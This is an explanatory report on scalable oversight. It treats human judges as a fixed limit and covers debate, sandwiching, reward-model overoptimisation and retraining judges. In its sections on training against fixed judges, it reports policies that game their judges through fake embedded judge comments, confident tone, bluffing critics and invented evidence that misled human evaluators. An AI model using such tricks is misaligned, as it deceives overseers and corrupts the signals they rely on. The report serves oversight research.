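# Human final judges as a fixed limit on AI oversight

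## Where the human judge sits in oversight schemes, and what is fixed about that judge

Developers train AI systems in part by rewarding the outputs that a judge approves of. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour once people can no longer judge it efficiently. Most of the schemes researchers have proposed use AI systems to help with the judging, but nearly all still depend at some point on a person, who improves much more slowly than the systems being judged.

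*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a person who has to rate a model's code without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run. Suppose the program is several thousand lines long and she must choose between two versions. She picks the one with clearer comments and a more confident summary. If that version doesn't work, she has rewarded code for looking as if it works, and she will do so again next time because she still can't see the difference. Running the program would help, but only with the faults that somebody thought to test for.

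In this report, the *policy* is the AI model in training. The *judge* is the person, AI model, or combination of them that gives the verdict used as the policy's reward. A *fixed judge* is one whose ability does not rise during training while the policy's does. *Judge hacking* means winning reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, as with the badly written but well-commented program.

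### Where the human step sits

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, such as the score in a game. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a human overseer who compares two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as developers now apply it to language models, many such comparisons train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which output people would prefer. The reward model then scores the outputs of the model being trained. Christiano and colleagues already saw that this makes evaluation awkward. When nobody knows the true reward function, people can evaluate the result only by how well it satisfies the human's preferences, the same preferences that trained it.

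Reinforcement learning from AI feedback moves the human judge further from individual outputs. In Constitutional AI, the best-known version, people write a list of rules, and an AI model uses them to criticise and revise outputs and to supply the feedback for training. People don't have to rate each answer, but they do have to write rules that match their intentions and notice when the model misapplies them.

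Other schemes involve a person more directly in the final judgment and try to make it easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A *critic*, an AI model that points out flaws in another model's output, can direct the lawyers to a few lines, and they can quickly judge whether those lines contain a flaw.

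*Debate* also addresses the possibility that the critic is wrong. Two AI players argue against each other before a judge, and each tries to win. If one includes a subtle error in its argument, the other has a reason to point it out and explain it.

In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, a step called *decomposition*. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers to settle the original one. Developers train the next model to imitate this process, then give the person copies of the new model for harder questions. The person directly answers the *leaf questions*, which are those at the bottom of the decomposition.

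*Recursive reward modelling* is a closely related scheme that uses RLHF at each level. Developers first train agents on simpler problems that people can judge. Those agents then help people judge agents working on harder problems, and the process repeats with still harder ones. Shah and colleagues think the difficulty is choosing the simpler problems.

| Scheme | Immediate source of the training signal | Human step |
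|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Reward model | Labels for a learned judge |
| AI feedback | AI model applying a constitution | Written rules |
| Rating with a critic | Person who has read the critic's notes | Final verdict |
| Debate | Judge of the exchange | Final verdict |
| Iterated amplification | Person helped by copies of the last model | Leaf questions, and at first the combining of answers |
| Recursive reward modelling | Reward model at each level | Labels for a learned judge, given with AI help |
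| AI rater working alone | The AI rater's own verdict | Test set by which people check the rater |

These positions shift in practice. A developer who wants to run millions of debates will train a model to stand in for the human judge, and people will then label data to train that model, as in RLHF.

The human judge is easiest to overlook in the last row. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI rater that searches the web and decides whether a sentence is factually accurate. It agreed with labels from high-quality human raters on 87.7% of 1,918 test sentences. Where those labels are mistaken, a correct AI verdict counts as an error.

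Jain and colleagues give three reasons for developers to keep a person in the chain, even though this rater beat ordinary human raters on average. They argue that AI raters still have weak spots where people do better, that human values change and only people can report them, and that an AI rater might one day sabotage the rating. The argument from values seems the hardest to rebut. A better fact-checker can replace a worse one, but judgments about what people want have no standard of accuracy unless people are consulted.

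Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and they measured how good that judgement is. They collected ratings from 416 paid online participants on 3,957 items, including transcripts in which an AI model might be lying and plans that might be unsafe. Committees of three unaided people, deciding by plurality, were right on 62.5% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. Both figures are low partly because the study included only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so they don't measure how often raters err in everyday labelling. But they suggest that on harder items, unaided people no longer outperform the models by enough to be an obvious authority over them.

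### What "fixed" means

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues attribute the difficulty of supervising AI systems to the pace, scale and opacity of the systems' actions. This difficulty reflects three separate limits of the human judge, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

One limit is the judge's reading time, memory and attention. The lawyer with the enormous contract knows contract law, but she doesn't have the months a full check would take, and by page 2,000 she has forgotten the definitions on page 40. AISI expects that a person auditing a stream of AI actions will find it hard to stay alert for the rare failure when nearly every action is fine.

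Another limit is the judge's knowledge. Shah and colleagues mention an overseer who has to rate a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. An extra hour with the board will not make a weak player see what a far stronger one sees. Asking for the reason behind a move does not always help either, since some good decisions may rest on statistical patterns that have no short description in words.

The remaining limit is that developers can't update a human judge the way they can an AI judge. If an AI judge falls for a certain trick, developers can retrain it on examples of the trick and compare the new version with the old on identical inputs. They can retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, but the labels come from people. The retraining brings the reward model closer to people's judgments of the new outputs, but doesn't make those judgments more accurate. Developers also can't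 restore a person to an earlier state. AISI raises this point about cross-examination, a debate rule that relies on snapshots of a debater's state of mind. Software allows such snapshots, but experiments with human debaters can only approximate them.

"Fixed" here means that human judges improve slowly and within limits. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters went from 75.1% to 82.7% correct as they gained practice.

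Shah and colleagues propose that, despite these limits, oversight should produce feedback as good as a person could give if she understood all the reasons for the AI system's output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. Such a judge would not be limited by knowledge or time. If she met this standard perfectly, she would not need updating either, because no trick would work on her. Any real judge, however well helped, meets it only approximately, so it matters a great deal whether a policy can find the remaining errors.

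### Honest equilibrium and what a proof of it leaves open

Much of the theoretical case for debate concerns what rational players would do. Take a debate in which each side chooses its own answer, neither has an advantage from speaking order, and the judge picks a winner. Write *W*(*s*, *t*) for the probability that the judge rules for a debater who uses strategy *s* against an opponent who uses *t*. Let *h* be honest play. Two honest debaters have equal chances, so *W*(*h*, *h*) = ½. There is an *honest equilibrium* if, for every strategy *s*,

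*W*(*s*, *h*) ≤ ½.

The inequality means that neither player can gain by departing from honest play while the other stays honest. Every value of *W* depends on the judge, so the inequality may hold for one judge and fail for another.

Proofs about debate typically assume that the judge is reliable on each small step and that the players play optimally. Optimal play is a strong assumption. Shah and colleagues explain that it takes into account the whole tree of possible arguments, of which the judge sees only one path. The original protocol also gave the honest debater unlimited computing power, an assumption that later theoretical work relaxed.

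A trained model in the honest role plays a weaker version of honesty, *h*′, and the inequality for *h* gives no guarantee for *h*′. Honesty can therefore lose during training even if perfect honesty never would, because a dishonest opponent may beat *h*′ with an argument that *h* would have refuted. Shah and colleagues discuss one such case, the obfuscated argument, in which a long chain of claims contains a false one, neither debater knows which it is, and the honest debater can only guess which claim to challenge.

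Whether training reaches the equilibrium also depends on how the players learn. They change in small steps, each in response to what won recently. In a game of this kind, they may circle an equilibrium without settling, as two people playing rock-paper-scissors will if each keeps countering the other's latest habit. The definition also permits ties. If the judge cannot tell a misleading strategy from an honest one, *W*(*s*, *h*) may be exactly ½. The honest equilibrium still exists in that case, but the reward does not correct a policy that has drifted into misleading play.

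Keeping training at honest play is harder still. The proof assumes a judge who is right about any small step a player might put to her, but a real person is right about most of the small steps that people normally meet. If continued training produces one misleading strategy that wins 52% of the time against honest play, the inequality is false for this person, even if it holds for the judge in the proof, and training will favour that strategy over honesty. The *erosion of honest play* is the gradual replacement of honest strategies by misleading ones as training continues against the same judge.

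Erosion isn't inevitable, because the honest debater trains too and may learn to answer the new trick in a way that the same person can follow. Shah and colleagues therefore say that a key requirement of debate is that getting away with a lie must be harder than refuting one, and they treat whether this holds as an open question. Experiments have mostly measured the supervisor's accuracy instead. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run debates before human judges, said that the studies he reviewed had raised this accuracy, but that the goal is to train models that are robustly truthful. He considered the field still quite far from that goal.

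### Sandwiching

If a task is beyond human ability, no answer key exists, so researchers testing these schemes can't score the judge. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable performance out of the model without the experts' help. The experts then grade the result.

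Cotra used medical advice as an example. People with no medical training would try to make a language model give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, and clinicians would then assess how well they had done. The hope is that a method for helping non-experts perform at expert level would also help experts judge superhuman work reliably.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions per condition, with or without a chat assistant, on two tasks. MMLU consists of exam questions that often need specialised knowledge. QuALITY consists of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

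| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The two tasks come close to isolating two of the limits described above, since participants lacked knowledge on MMLU and time on QuALITY. In both cases, conversation with an unreliable model made up more than half of the shortfall. But each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no supervisor of superhuman work would. Their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as only 81% of answers were correct on the MMLU questions where the group's combined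 confidence reached its maximum of 99%.

More recently, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) extended the design to open-ended tasks in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. They tested whether non-experts could direct a model in specifying a website by choosing among options in a tree of small decisions. With GPT-5, the resulting documents satisfied 67% of the intended requirements, against 50% after free-form chat. The headline gain of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with which free-form chat did unusually badly; compared with Google's standard coding tool, the gain was about 19%. In the main experiments, one language model played the non-expert and another graded the documents. The researchers checked both against people, but the results are better evidence about the method of asking questions than about human judgement.

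The main limit of sandwiching is the size and kind of gap it can test between judge and model. Experts must be able to mark the work, so the gap stays within the human range. Hiding a story from a judge leaves her reasoning intact, as Shah and colleagues observe, whereas a future system may also reason and persuade better than she does. Some researchers use a weak language model as the judge to widen the gap, but such a judge may be too poor at following arguments to represent a person. Going from "non-experts reached expert level" to "experts will reach superhuman level" is therefore an extrapolation, and it is weakest where the larger gap includes abilities that the smaller one did not.

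Bowman and colleagues also kept the model unchanged throughout their experiment, so they did not test the effects of updating it. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that the model stated confidently and plausibly, but it could not learn which false claims they would accept.

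## How training against a fixed judge makes dishonest answers win

A model in training changes after every batch of verdicts toward whatever the judge has just approved, whereas the model in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues stayed fixed.

### Why training reinforces the judge's errors

In a typical training step, the policy writes several answers to one question. They differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The judge scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely and answers like the lower-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with other questions.

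Suppose that one of eight answers is wrong, but the judge accepts it because it cites an impressive theorem that doesn't apply. The algorithm receives only the score, so it reinforces this answer as it would a correct one, and the policy starts to cite inapplicable theorems slightly more often. The judge hasn't changed, so these citations still work, and training reinforces them more often because there are more of them. Similarly, if the judge marks down correct answers that admit some doubt, the policy will stop admitting doubt. All of this can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and without the policy representing the answer as false.

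Random errors alone would not make training backfire. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what happens when a judge's score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer that scores *s* is

E[*X* | *X* + *Z* = *s*] = *s* · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

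If the noise in the judge's scores varies as much as quality does, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. It can fall only if the judge's errors are larger for some kinds of answer than for others, so that a search for high scores favors those kinds. Misleading answers are the obvious candidate, because they aren't limited to the facts and can contain whatever the judge likes to read.

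### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a judge gives an honest answer a score of 2.0. Scores for misleading drafts are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy writes *n* misleading drafts and submits the one with the highest score.

| Misleading drafts (*n*) | Expected best score | Expected best score if a critic takes 1.5 off each draft |
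|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.74 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.35 |

This is a good judge. Only about one misleading draft in 44 scores above the honest answer, so she would be right about 98% of the time if she compared the honest answer with a misleading draft picked at random. But the policy picks the draft she scores highest, so a misleading draft beats the honest answer once the policy has somewhere between 10 and 100 to choose from.

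The critic moves the crossing to between 1,000 and 10,000 drafts. To have an even chance of beating the honest answer, the policy needs about 31 drafts without the critic and about 3,000 with it. But the expected best score grows without limit, roughly as √(2 ln *n*), so a fixed deduction can only delay the crossing. With a million drafts, the expected best score reaches 4.86, and the critic would have to deduct 2.86 for the honest answer to tie. Under these assumptions, only a critic that improves with the policy can prevent the crossing.

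This result depends mostly on the assumption that the honest answer gets a single draft. If the policy could also write the honest answer in many ways, with scores around 2.0 and the same spread, the best honest draft would stay 2 points ahead at every *n*. If honest drafts had half the spread, deception would still win, but only after more than 10,000 drafts. With a real judge, the outcome therefore depends on how much more misleading answers can vary than honest ones in ways that raise their score.

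Experimental evidence supports the illustration's treatment of optimisation as a search through random draws, though not its particular numbers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. When they optimised against the small models, the gains in quality closely followed a formula derived from using noisy comparisons to pick among draws from a normal distribution.

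Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, tested a setup close to the illustration, with up to 20 drafts for each of ten programming questions. As the number of drafts grew, the judge approved more of the selected programs even though fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic as well brought no statistically significant gain. An improving critic may still be needed in longer searches, since in the illustration a fixed critic is also enough at 20 drafts and fails only after a thousand.

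### Training against a frozen AI judge

To measure true quality during training, researchers need an answer key or a substitute for one. Gao and colleagues used a substitute because enough human labels would have cost too much. In place of humans, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimised the policy against the proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

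When the policy wrote *n* answers and submitted the one that the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant α describes the early gain and β the growing loss, and the peak comes at *d* = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at nearly the same distance. Both were small, however, and trained long before models routinely reasoned at length before answering.

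Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used much more capable models and competition mathematics problems with known answers. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below this and soon passed it.

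In the baseline, the policy played "Alice", who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. The judge gave eight independent verdicts, and Alice's reward *r* was the share in her favour. In the debate condition, the same policy also played "Bob", a critic who read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. Bob's reward was 1 − *r*. Both players could reason privately first, but the judge saw only what they wrote for it. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. That run gives a rough ceiling for what a better judge could achieve.

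They measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is more useful here than accuracy. For example, suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge is right 85% of the time and has an MCC of 0.63. After the policy learns to please the judge, the judge accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is still 72%, but its MCC has fallen to 0.20 because it now accepts nearly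 everything.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, and inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

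| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The absolute gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the stability. Some of this stability may be due to slower learning, since they trained the debaters with a learning rate four times lower and used only half of each batch to improve Alice's solutions. A policy that learns more slowly would also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggested that both had roughly stopped improving after 40% of training, and accuracy did not collapse afterwards.

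Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the baseline went wrong sooner and a single critique helped less. Bob relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge, but here it brought accuracy almost back to what debate had achieved with the normal judge, even though both players behaved less honestly than the researchers had hoped.

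The experiment also helps explain why tricks win over skill. When the researchers trained the policy on a fifth of the data, its ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics, so a trick learned on a few problems may work on all of them.

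### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob's reward depends on the same judge, so training can also teach him to hack the judge. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the study, add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept Bob from explaining a subtle error at length when that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

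Telling the critic, Bob, to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of his instructions said that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions, while another told him to present the strongest case against Alice. Bob ended up finding fault in the same way under both, because the reward was the same. Training also overrode an instruction telling Alice to give wrong answers, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak.

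A further test suggests that the judge was one of the things limiting Bob's performance. The researchers trained him using the known answers, rewarding him in one version for classifying solutions correctly and in another for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. He learned to classify solutions well, but learned to persuade the judge only slowly. A critic may recognise an error and still fail to convince this judge of it.

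*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result from a similar experiment. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, working on the harder problems of an older mathematics benchmark. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen itself. The experiment compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for one answer before the judge. With Llama as the judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than consultancy but less accurate ones than training on the known answers. With Qwen as the judge, the methods gave similar results.

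In the longer of their two debate formats, however, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last.

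Solutions improved while the judge got worse, plausibly because the training algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem with one another. Even if the judge rejects most attempts, correct ones gain because it rejects them slightly less often. A proposer can thus stay honest even when the critic is dishonest. This may not last, because the proposer would learn nothing from a judge that rejected everything.

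Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and say they put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen could already solve most of the problems at the start, and that Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning, which artificially created room for improvement. The two studies' findings are closer than their headlines suggest. In both, debate helped the solver but the critic learned to exploit the judge, and the more favourable result came with a length limit on the critic.

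How much the critic's dishonesty matters depends on how developers plan to use the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton intend to keep only Alice's first answer, so they can accept lies from Bob, the critic, as long as Alice improves. A developer who also wants to show Bob's critiques to human reviewers needs Bob to be honest.

Evidence is unsettled on whether the critic has to improve during training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they conclude that training the critic alongside the policy is essential. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a static critic may outperform a trained one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic without debate training helped only if it was already better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

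### Evidence from human judges

The best-known experiment with people is an older one, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which asked human evaluators to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people recruited online judged answers to questions about long stories from QuALITY, reduced to two answer choices. They had three minutes per question and could see the story and the model's argument. Ten students with programming experience judged solutions to programming problems from the APPS benchmark. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

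The training reward came from stand-ins for these people. For the story questions, the stand-in was a reward model trained either on human verdicts about similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, it was the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The experiment therefore tests whether tricks learned against a stand-in also work on people.

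| Change after RLHF | Stories, specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong human verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness hardly changed. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't getting lazier. The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

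Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and disagreed. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the software cut each one off after a few hundred. For 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Because the policy could not learn to be right and the reward model could not have checked whether it was, the policy could only learn to persuade.

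Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall. They did not rerun the human evaluations or the programming experiment.

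In a reply published with the criticism, Wen and colleagues said the missing story simulated real supervision, in which people have no time to check long documents. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. The first point has some force, since scalable oversight has to deal with judges who can't check the answer. But in that case the policy would know more than its judge. This policy mostly had no way of knowing the answer either, so it wasn't choosing between a correct answer it knew and a false one that sounded better.

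The human verdicts are not in dispute. Together with the criticism, they show that when a reward cannot track correctness, training can produce answers that mislead real people more often. They don't show how often this happens when the reward carries some information about the truth. The programming result is more reliable, because the software cut off only about a third of those problems, and Chandna and colleagues would themselves be somewhat surprised if these cutoffs explained most of the effect.

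Experiments with frozen AI judges fill part of the gap, because researchers can track the judge's errors through thousands of training steps. They show that a policy with unlimited access to an unchanging judge finds the judge's weaknesses, and they let researchers compare remedies under identical conditions. But they are a poor guide to how a policy would learn to fool people, or how quickly. A person who sees the same odd comment in 90% of solutions will probably become suspicious, which the frozen judge never did. People also tire, though, and have biases that an AI judge may lack. Kenton and colleagues also note that their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, so the gap between them may differ in kind from the gap between a person and a superhuman system.

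Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI models to do most of the judging in future training, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. They hypothesise that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to the training process to prevent it. If they are right, a better judge only postpones the problem. Human auditors would face it less often, but the answers they check would already have passed an AI judge.

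### Retraining the judge

The obvious remedy is to keep retraining the learned judge on new human labels for the policy's latest answers. If the policy has learned to write long answers because the judge overrates them, people will mark down the worst of these, and the updated judge will stop rewarding them.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) shows that retraining the evaluator can help when the new labels are reliable. The policy played Game24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24, and a learned evaluator scored its attempts. With the evaluator frozen, its scores on the training batch climbed from about 3 to over 80 between iterations 250 and 1,500, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. A better frozen evaluator failed in the same way within a few hundred updates. Continually retraining the evaluator on the policy's own attempts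 helped. But a computer can check a solution to Game24, so every new label was correct.

Human labels are different. Write *m* for the learned judge's score of an answer, *h* for the score that the human labellers would give it, and *t* for its true quality. The learned judge's error has two parts:

*m* − *t* = (*m* − *h*) + (*h* − *t*).

Retraining reduces only the first part. The second part is the people's own error. Some of it is carelessness, which averages out over many labels. The rest is *systematic error*, which people share and repeat, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it. If most labellers take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, retraining will teach the judge to copy that mistake more accurately.

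Retraining the learned judge may push the policy toward tricks that also fool the human labellers. Each round removes the reward for tricks that fool only the judge, so the policy then gains most from those that fool both. Reducing errors that people share requires changing the protocol or the questions, not just collecting more labels of the same kind.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues has the same limit. They found that beyond about 2,000 labels, adding more made the proxy models harder to exploit. But the labels came from the gold model, whose scores also served as the truth, so *h* − *t* was zero by design. The experiment measures how far a learned judge drifts from its labeller and doesn't test whether the labeller is right.

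Even with accurate labellers, more labels help less and less. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain in true quality from optimising against labelled comparisons is at most

σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence that the policy may use up, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with *M* has a simple explanation. The comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and they carry no information about any others. The best that a policy can do is to pick the best relevant answer among those 2*M*, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of a logarithm, as in the illustration above.

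If every answer is relevant (*p* = 1) and *K* is large enough not to matter, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much human work raises the limit by 38%. The proof covers noisy labels but not systematic error. If labellers consistently prefer worse answers of some kind, the achievable gain can be even lower.

Retraining the judge on new human labels is also slow. The frozen evaluators for Game24 failed within a few hundred updates, which a computer can run far faster than people can label a new batch of long answers. Retraining also still depends on people judging answers without help. Kenton and colleagues think debate has a better chance than repeated retraining of keeping up as models improve, because the critic that helps the judge is as capable as the policy.

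### Knowing when to stop

When true quality rises before it falls, developers cannot see the peak, so they cannot tell when to stop training. In the baseline run of Kenton and colleagues, the reward rose both before and after the peak, and only the answer key showed that quality had started to fall. The formula of Gao and colleagues puts the peak at *d* = α/2β, but estimating α and β requires scores from the gold model. On a task that needs human judgement because it has no answer key, a developer has no gold model either.

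A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier. The penalty can limit the damage, but the developer still has to decide how large to make it. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting *K* grow in proportion to log(*pM*), which at least ties the limit to the amount of human data. But their *p* is a simplification, and their rule assumes that labels differ from true quality only by random noise.

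Developers can also mix in some problems with known answers and stop training when accuracy on those begins to fall. This works to the extent that the policy starts to exploit the judge at the same point on both kinds of problem. It may well start earlier on problems without known answers, where the judge is probably less reliable. For those problems, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest research that uses a stronger AI judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the correct answers. This is useful for comparing methods with small models, but a developer can't do it when its strongest model is the one in training.

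The most direct check is to have people inspect a sample of answers. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, developers who did this would probably have noticed no decline, because the later programs looked better to people with programming experience. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it met a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

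Debate makes training for too long less harmful. If accuracy levels off instead of collapsing, the extra training wastes computing power but doesn't make the model worse. Kenton and colleagues could confirm that accuracy levelled off because they had the answers. On tasks without an answer key, a developer would have to assume that accuracy levels off as it did in mathematics, and the judge may find a persuasive falsehood in those tasks harder to recognise than a wrong calculation.

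## AI assistance for human judges: critiques, evidence and shared rating

Debate training rewards the critic for convincing the judge, so the critic can learn to exploit her. Developers can instead have a model help the judge without rewarding it for persuading her. This removes one incentive to mislead, but the model may still be wrong, and she may not notice.

A critic can point the lawyer with the enormous contract to a possible flaw, but she still has to decide whether it is real. Another assistant might look up court rulings on a disputed clause and show her the relevant passages without comment. That makes up for some of what she doesn't know, but she must work out what the rulings mean for this contract. Or an AI rater could approve the clauses it is confident about and send her the rest. This saves most of her time, but she gets the hardest clauses and never sees any it approved by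 mistake.

### Critics

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied whether a model can put into words the flaws that it can detect. They compared the quality of three answers: a typical answer from the model, the answer out of several that a discriminator (a model that predicts whether an answer is flawed) rated best, and the answer out of several that drew the least severe critique. If the discriminator's choices are better than those based on critiques, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't explain.

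On simple tasks, selecting answers using critiques gave better results than selecting them with the discriminator. This was partly because people had checked whether each critique was valid, so the critic's results also reflected human work. For a fairer comparison, the researchers replaced this check with a model that predicts how helpful people would find a critique. A critique is only useful if somebody can tell a real flaw from an invented one, and these schemes rely on humans to do that.

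McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI, including CriticGPT, to find errors in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the critics found more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, mostly in non-code tasks.

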